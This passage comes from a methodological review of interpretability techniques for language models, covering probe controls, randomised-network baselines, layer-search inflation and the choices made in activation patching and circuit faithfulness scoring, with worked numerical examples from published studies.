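| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally good at tagging, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn 92.8% of the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech, because a probe that memorised each word's usual tag could also do well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to limit complexity, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. With two hidden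 layers, it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher on accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it.

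Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising, but doesn't show that it did. The control also tests for only one shortcut, which is memorising a label for each word. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less clear how to construct a control for a property of a whole sentence. Truth is such a property. If whole sentences are given random labels and every test sentence is new, the probe can't use the labels it memorised in training.

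### The dispute over simple probes

Many researchers had preferred simple probes even before this work, on the view that a simple probe finds structure in the activations while a complex one learns the task for itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this distinction. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between the activations *R* and the labels *T*:

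*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting that error from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so the researcher should use the best probe available, however complex, rather than choose a weaker one on purpose.

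Most of what a part-of-speech probe needs is in the word itself, so a high score is weak evidence of what BERT, a language model from 2018, does with the sentence. In English, for example, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's vectors therefore supplied 0.16 bits more, or 4.4% of the total. The estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9%.

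Pimentel and colleagues also objected that control tasks give each word one fixed tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution is then a lookup table, and a probe gets higher selectivity for being worse at learning that table, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Their argument also undermines their own measure, as they acknowledge. If every sentence produces a different set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A researcher with a perfect probe would then learn about the language and nothing about the model. Probing can still study how easily a probe extracts the information, but they knew of almost no attempt to define that ease.

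Simple probes are no safer than complex ones in two respects when testing whether an expected concept is present. They can miss information, as linear probes for black and white did in Othello-GPT. They can also use the wrong information, because a confounder may be just as easy to read linearly as the target concept. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which uses linear probes throughout, warns that they may exploit correlations with unrelated properties of words. The advantage of a simple probe is that when it succeeds, the information is in a form that needs little further computation, which makes it more plausible that later layers could use it.

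In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a different problem with control tasks. They trained 200 vectors to place before each sentence, like an instruction, and had GPT-2 produce the part-of-speech tag without a separate classifier. They also ran each method on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
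|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting reached 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective of the three methods. But on the random network it did little better than always giving the most common tag, which scores 12.58%, so by that standard it learned the least on its own. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the control task's assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. When they reset GPT-2's weights, accuracy on random tags also fell, to 7.66% for prompting and 45.71% for the nonlinear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's power and how clearly the network represents the word.

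The random-network result also leaves open whether prompting can memorise. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained vectors may work by steering GPT-2's own layers, which is difficult when those layers are random. If so, the 13.14% would reflect prompting's need for a working network rather than an inability to memorise.

### Controls in current use

Researchers argued about probe complexity mostly from 2019 to 2022. Belinkov describes two compromises that came out of the debate: reporting accuracy for probes of several sizes, and measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalizes complex probes. He also reports a later finding that the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues and that of Hewitt and Liang are almost equivalent in practice. Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in their 2026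 survey.

Many recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across examples and retraining the probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *To See or To Please* (2026) randomly labeled 1,000 inputs of a single kind for each of three vision-language models, and its probe scored no higher than 53% at any layer. The same type of probe separated ordinary inputs from "blind" ones with at least 99% accuracy.

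Shuffled labels are a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. If each example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples, however much it can memorise. A score at chance therefore shows that the training and test sets do not overlap and that the evaluation code works, but not that the probe has little capacity. It also does not answer the objection in *To See or To Please* that any two groups of inputs may be separable, because random labels split one kind of input into groups that differ only by accident, whereas the ordinary and blind inputs could differ in many ways.

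A more informative control randomises the labels but preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang's task does for each word. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the activations at that position and their labels.

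All 50 real probes beat this second control. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position does not explain their success. A researcher can use the same method with any recorded confounder, for example by shuffling labels only among prompts with the same source and format. But if two labels are aliased, every such group has just one label, so shuffling changes nothing.

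Another useful baseline does not use the network and sets a floor of the kind Garg describes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on the frequencies of short character sequences in the text. The paper also compresses activations to 64 random combinations of their entries, but rightly does not treat the result as a chance baseline, since the compressed vectors keep some of the original information.

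### Probes trained without the concept

Memorisation and confounding have different causes, though researchers often treat them as a single problem. A probe that memorises has stored accidental links between its training examples and their labels. A confounded probe reads a real property of the activations that does predict the label. It can be linear, do well on held-out examples, and easily outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels.

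The probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained without images of the target concept show how strong this effect can be. The researchers studied ResNet50, an image classifier, and concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran this probe on more images without the concept until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the original negatives, so the training data for the second horse probe contained no horses.

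They tested both probes on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without. Averaged over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes scored 81% and the false-positive probes 74%. Guessing would score 50%, so the false-positive probes kept 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 points above chance. The ordinary probes fitted all their training images perfectly, so they probably memorised some accidental details, but those would not help on new images. The false-positive probes' accuracy above chance must come from properties that images of the concept share with false positives and that other images tend to lack. For "car", pictures generated to strongly activate the probe showed road and vegetation.

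The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. The 0.62 probably overstates how much the ordinary probes relied on confounders. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues selected the false positives because the first probe scored them highly, and trained both probes against the same negatives. Both choices push the second probe's direction towards the first's, including any noise in it.

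Some shared properties may be part of the concept. A cow that the probe mistakes for a horse has four legs and a coat, which help make a horse recognisable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for an irrelevant direction. The probes evidently captured part of the concept as well as its usual surroundings.

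These figures come from one image model and do not show how large the effect is in language models, but the procedure can easily be applied to them. A researcher with a cat probe could run it on sentences without cats, collect the ones it wrongly flags, and train a second probe on those. The researcher would not need to have thought of the confounder in advance. If most of the flagged sentences mentioned sofas and kitchens, reading them would suggest that household scenes are the confounder.

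### Randomised networks

Another baseline keeps the architecture and the data but replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named the problem this baseline addresses after a neuroscience demonstration. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown, because they had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for the number.

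Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. They averaged each sentence's activations and looked for sentiment (whether the review was favourable). Several of the main axes of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

The correlations alone are weak evidence, because about one in twenty unrelated axes would pass that threshold by luck. The probe's success probably has a different cause, which is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Sentences with "wonderful" and "dreadful" enter as different vectors and remain different when they leave, although the network has learned nothing about film reviews. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own control. Features in three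 untrained models scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as a significance test. The researcher resets the weights *B* times, trains a probe on each resulting network, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

One study compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 random networks, using 1,000 review sentences. The sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. A researcher who compared BERT only with guessing would have concluded that every layer represents sentiment.

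The sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails if even one random network does as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers. Correcting for a search over 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks for *p* to get as low as 0.05/12.

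Passing this test shows only that training made the label easier to read from the activations. A confounded cat probe could pass easily, because a trained model may represent household scenes much more clearly than a random one does.

### Searching over layers and token positions

Researchers rarely know in advance where a model represents a concept, so they train probes at many layers and token positions and report the best one. Suppose they try 40 layers and three positions, and test each of the 120 probes on 100 examples. If the activations contain nothing relevant, each probe will score about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 120 independent probes will score about 63% on average, and the chance that at least one passes a significance test at 0.05 is 99.8%.

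Searches of this size are common. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first narrowed the search to five layers, then compared three types of probe and three ways of choosing tokens at each layer, for a total of 45 combinations.

Choosing the best layer usually inflates the score less than in the example, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the score of the best of 12 layers with that of a layer chosen on separate data, and found a difference of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Searching over layers also can't explain results such as those of Heidari and colleagues, whose evaluation direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best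 layer. With 100 prompts in each group and no real signal, the best of 80 independent layers would reach only about 0.6.

Choosing the layer on data that the final test does not use removes this inflation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, repeatedly training on most of it and scoring on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeats both the layer choice and the test over 50 splits of the data. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times, and layer 33 8 times. So the score may be sound, but there is little reason to say that the model represents correctness at layer 30 in particular.

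This precaution doesn't cover every choice. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the researchers chose layers using two random seeds and scored them on a third, but they disclose that they picked the settings for their main analysis after seeing the search results. This probably matters little here, since the probe scored 83.1% and a shuffled-label control scored 12.0%, but it could change the conclusion if the scores were closer.

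Choosing the layer on separate data does not help if those data contain the same confounder as the training data. The search then favours layers where the confounder is easiest to read, and the final test confirms the choice. For example, we cannot tell from Jayabahu's ally trials at which layers a truth probe will reverse on rival trials, so we would need rival trials as well to choose a layer.

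## Choosing the contrast prompts and the metric for activation patching

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information in an activation, which probing cannot. But the researcher has to choose a contrast prompt, the direction in which to copy activations between prompts, and a metric for scoring the output. Each of these choices can change whether a component looks important or irrelevant.

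### The patching procedure

Many patching studies use indirect object identification, a task in which a model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022, when they identified a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

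1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the contrast prompt, for example the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the contrast prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

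The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest, such as each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions).

To score the output, researchers often use logits, the numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The logit difference (LD) here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The normalised score is

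score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference for "Mary".

Patching scores for different components can add up to more than 1, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the component accounts for three quarters of the change in output. If an early head affects the output only through a later one, and the later one depends on nothing else that changed, restoring either head has the same effect, so both would score 0.75.

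### What the contrast prompt leaves unchanged

Patching can miss a component that responds only to something the two prompts share. In the example, "John" occurs twice in the clean prompt and "Mary" occurs twice in the contrast prompt. A component that detects only that some name has occurred before gives the same output for both, so it scores 0 even if the model depends on it. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not check for repetition. If the contrast prompt instead changes the second "John" to "Carol", all three names are different, and the component can show an effect.

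The table lists this and other contrasts, giving only the names in each sentence.

| Names in the prompt | Answer | Position of the answer | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (clean) | Mary | First | John |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Second | Mary |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | First | Mary |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | Second | John |
| Mary and Paul … Paul | Mary | First | Paul |
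| Mary and John … Carol | None | None | None |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | None | None |

When the contrast prompt is "Mary and John … Mary", an effect suggests that the component helps the model choose between the two names. But the answer, its position and the repeated name all change together, so this contrast can't separate their effects. A researcher who expects a head to represent the name "Mary" would see the expected effect even if the head represented only that the answer is the first name.

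"John and Mary … Mary" keeps the answer's position fixed, so if patching a head has an effect, that would rule out the head encoding only the position. "John and Mary … John" changes the position but not the answer. If the patched activation encodes "the answer is the first name", the model may now answer "John", and if it encodes "Mary", the answer should stay the same. The clean and corrupted logit differences should be nearly equal for this prompt, so the researcher has to use the raw logit difference, because normalizing would mean dividing by roughly zero. "Mary and Paul … Paul" helps to separate a head that promotes "Mary" from one that suppresses "John".

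The contrast prompt "Alice and Bob … Carol" changes everything about the names. Patching with it can expose most components that process names, but an effect gives little information about what any of them does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends narrow contrasts for exploring what a component tracks and varied ones for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

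Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of contrast prompt affects which heads activation patching detects in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured effects by probability, they detected neither of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names, and they missed most of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. The two repeated-name heads may have been missed partly because their effects were too small to reach the threshold.

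*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) uses three contrasts to investigate why language models miscount letters. It starts from prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. Changing only the word cannot expose a component that holds just the letter to look for, and changing only the letter cannot expose one that holds just the spelling of "apple". The correct count changes from one to two when either the word or the letter changes, and to zero when both do, so a component that holds the count could show an effect in all three contrasts.

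The study found no attention head with an interpretable role in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. It used several contrasts, so this negative result is harder to attribute to one bad choice. However, the study kept only pairs in which the model leaned towards the correct answer on the clean prompt, although most of the models performed close to chance. The patching results may therefore not apply to many of the failures the study was meant to explain.

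### Restoring behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run, is called denoising. It tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising even when no random noise is involved. This tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

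Heimersheim and Nanda use simple circuits to show that restoring activations in the corrupted run and corrupting them in the clean run can give opposite results. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only if component A carries "Nobel" and component B carries "Peace" (an AND circuit). If the contrast prompt is two unrelated words, restoring A alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because B still carries the wrong word. But corrupting either A or B in the clean run removes "Prize".

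Suppose two heads form an OR circuit, in which either head alone can copy "Mary" to the output. Corrupting one head has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back "Mary".

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| A OR B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising alone would miss both components of the AND circuit, and noising alone would miss both components of the OR circuit. Real models also have redundancy like the OR circuit's. For example, GPT-2 small has backup name movers that become active when researchers disable the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising would show only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

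Denoising can also overstate a late component's role. In a more detailed version of the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring one late neuron is enough to produce "Prize", because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components. This result does not show that the neuron stores the phrase by itself.

### Random noise, probability and logit difference

Early studies of factual recall often corrupted prompts with random noise. In causal tracing (Meng et al., 2022), the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restores activations and checks whether the probability of "Paris" recovers. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum".

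On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect in the middle layers, around layer 16. This peak had seemed to show where the model recalls facts. Replacing the subject with a different one made the peak much less obvious, and one-fifth to one-half as high across the settings tested.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because such inputs never appeared in training. On clean name prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that guide this attention brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 when the contrast was another sentence, but only to 0.49 when it was noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results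 from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

The metric also affected which heads patching detected. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce its preference for the correct name. With the second name swapped, the logit difference detected both, but the probability metric missed one. The corrupted model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head had to score about −0.027 or lower to count as harmful, and the missed head scored −0.022. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head.

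Probability also exaggerates effects when the model is close to switching answers. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 0.2% to 1.8%. Raising it from −1 to 1 would raise the probability from 27% to 73%, although the component added 2 to the logit difference in both cases.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can raise the score. The corrupted model strongly prefers "John", and damage can weaken that preference. If the damage makes the two names equally likely, the logit difference in the example rises from −3 to 0 and the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The patch appears to restore half of the behaviour without restoring any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers can catch this by checking each answer's logit or log probability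 separately.

Later studies have often followed Zhang and Nanda in using replacement prompts and logit differences. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do so in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and fix the contrast prompts for each example so that all methods are tested in the same way. They add that no metric is perfect, and that the contrast and the metric both help define the task. For example, if the contrast prompt replaces a name with a random one, the model's task is to choose the correct name over a random name.

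Datta and colleagues also used a logit difference, but subtracted the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers. This metric can be positive even when the model is wrong. If the correct count has a logit of 2 and the two wrong answers have logits of 3 and 0, the metric is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, although the model would choose the answer with a logit of 3. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

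### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers sometimes check a patching result by editing the model's weights where it points. If causal tracing points to layer 6 and an edit at layer 6 changes the model's answer, the two results seem to support each other. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly.

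"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) compares how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer for each fact with how well the editing method ROME could insert a false fact there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

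In Hase and colleagues' tests, ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. A successful edit at layer 6 was therefore very weak evidence that the fact was stored there, since the edit would probably have worked at layer 13 or 17 as well. Asking a suspected extrovert how to liven up a party gives weak evidence for the same reason. Success rates this high also leave little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, which may partly account for how little it explained. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

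Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing tests which activations carry a fact, while editing tests where a change of weights can alter the answer. An edit to one layer may override information that accumulates in others. They do not conclude that causal tracing is useless or that its locations are wrong.

### Averages that hide different mechanisms

Patching scores vary between prompts, and researchers usually report an average. A head that scores 0.3 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The second pattern could mean that the model handles the two halves differently.

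This happens with the order of the names. In half of the usual prompts, the answer comes first (ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John"), and in the other half it comes second (BABA, as in "John and Mary … John"). *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the task as a whole but was involved only in BABA prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and these circuits fell into one ABBA group and one BABA group.

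Averages can hide the same problem in steering. In another case from *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a steering direction had a smooth average effect but pushed a significant fraction of examples the wrong way. Reporting the variance would reveal such cases. Removing examples until the variance is small would not solve the problem, because the researcher might be selecting the examples that fit the hypothesis.

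Some averaging methods make it harder to see that a component matters only in some cases. Datta and colleagues weighted each score by its own size so that near-zero scores would not dilute strong ones. If nine scores are 0 and one is 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.05, but their weighted average is 0.5. A component that scores 0.5 in one case out of ten then gets the same average as one that scores 0.5 in all ten.

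Automatic circuit search can also combine different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
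|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. But 15% of its connections occurred only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who did not know about the mixture could easily have presented the circuit as a single mechanism.

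A single task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit was faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit was, and in seven neither was. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

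### Scores for whole circuits

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit, meaning that they replace its activations to remove the information it carries. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in this procedure:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
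- what to put in place of the original activations
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

One study compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices, and that seemingly minor changes could greatly alter a given circuit's score.

One way to test whether a circuit behaves like the full model is to run the clean prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit, so that information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Another is to run the corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations of the circuit's components. Those components can then also send clean information through connections outside the circuit, so a circuit that lacks an important connection could pass the second test but fail the first.

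Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, not just the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness scores depend on the contrast for the same reason ordinary patching scores do. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing activations with averages or with values from another prompt removes only information that varies across the prompts. The components outside the circuit still supply the information the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

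The formula used to score a circuit also affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, the circuit's is 2.4, and the fully corrupted model's is −3. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 80%. Mueller and colleagues measure both differences from the fully corrupted model's, which gives 5.4/6, or 90%. They also use separate measures for two goals that a single score can confuse. One measure is higher when a circuit improves performance, and the other penalises any departure from the full model. Leaving out heads that favour the wrong name can improve the first measure and worsen the second.

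### Circuits that change with the data and the method

A different sample of prompts can also produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) redrew samples of prompts and found that the resulting circuits varied in structure and often reproduced the model's behavior poorly. Paraphrasing the prompts caused less variation, and two circuits shared, on average, 80% of the connections found in either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more stable search method and recommends searching separately for each sentence template, because different templates activate different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the question of whether a circuit that changes when researchers swap in equivalent examples captures the concept or cues specific to the dataset. Confounded probes raise the same question.

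Circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy sequences of common or rare tokens, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed in structure, but connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search may pick one of many interchangeable circuits.

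Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the tokens, running 15,840 combinations of published choices, including the search objective, ablation, corruption and metric, on GPT-2 small and the name task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mostly used. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it mainly in late layers.

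The metric was the most influential single choice, but holding it constant still left disagreement in 59.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the figure fell to 27.1%. At equal size, the statements were also more consistent than those for random circuits, so the method finds some structure.

Mahale argues that these circuits were not interchangeable, because they tended to get different prompts right. This is less convincing for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time and may not have carried out the task. The study covers one model and one task, and the discarded combinations fell unevenly across the metrics, so it doesn't show how often published circuits would change under another analysis. It does show that a circuit found with one set of choices can poorly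 predict the circuit found with another.

### Using several contrasts and reporting disagreement

A researcher can first list hypotheses about what the component might represent, then choose contrasts for which they predict different results. For the name task, the component might represent the answer's name, its position, or whether any name repeats. Suppose a head has an effect with "Mary and John … Mary" and "John and Mary … John", but none with "John and Mary … Mary". This supports position over name, but averaging the three results would hide that evidence.

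Even when the contrast stays the same, results can differ between metrics, samples of prompts, or noising and denoising. If a head appears important when measured by probability but not by logit difference, the researcher should check for damage to the model and for the tipping-point effect before interpreting the result. If the result changes with a new sample, the original sample may have been too small or had an unusual mix of prompts. A difference between noising and denoising may indicate an AND or OR circuit.

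Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with one row for each patching experiment and one column for each metric. Showing ABBA and BABA prompts separately, with the spread of scores for each, would also help. Researchers should choose the main contrast, direction and metric before seeing the results. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so five contrasts, two directions and three metrics produce 4,320 scores. As in a search over layers, some of these will be large by chance, so any head the researcher picks out needs a test on fresh prompts.

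For choices that should not affect the conclusion, Mahale proposes reporting how often the analyses agree. Suppose that ten reasonable analyses of the same contrast produce three different conclusions, reached by six, three and one of them. The most common conclusion has a 60% share. The probability that two different analyses disagree is

1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.6.

These figures depend on which analyses the researcher includes, and ten analyses that share a bad contrast can agree perfectly. The researcher therefore has to list the contrasts and claim only what they support. If a head restores "Mary" only when the second name changes, the researcher should report that result. Calling it the head that identifies the indirect object would require results from the other contrasts.

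## Patching or steering along a single direction

The patching experiments above replaced whole activations. A researcher who already has a candidate direction can make a narrower change by moving an activation along that direction and leaving the rest unchanged. If the output then changes as expected, that alone doesn't establish that the direction encodes the target concept, because the edit can produce an activation that would never occur when the model runs normally.

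### Combining two unrelated directions

Suppose that a component has activation *a* on prompt A and *b* on prompt B, and that the prompts differ only in the target concept. To patch from A into B along a unit vector *v*, the researcher replaces the projection of *b* onto *v* with that of *a*:

patched activation = *b* + (*a*·*v* − *b*·*v*) *v*.

Patching along a direction *v* can change the output only if the two activations differ along *v* and later parts of the model are affected by changes along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that *v* can have both properties by combining two unrelated directions, each supplying one.

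Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. The activations differ by *d* along *u*₁, but nothing later in the model reads *u*₁. Later layers do respond to *u*₂, but both prompts have the same value along it. Patching along *u*₁ adds *d* *u*₁, which has no effect on the output. Patching along *u*₂ adds nothing, because there is no difference to copy. Now take *v* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2. The projections onto *v* differ by *d*/√2, so the patch adds

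(*d*/√2) *v* = (*d*/2) *u*₁ + (*d*/2) *u*₂.

The *u*₁ part has no effect on the output, but the *u*₂ part changes it. The patch converts a difference that the model doesn't use into movement along *u*₂, where the activation is normally constant. Patching *u*₁ and *u*₂ together would add only *d* *u*₁ and leave the output unchanged, so patching one direction can change the output even when replacing the whole activation does not.

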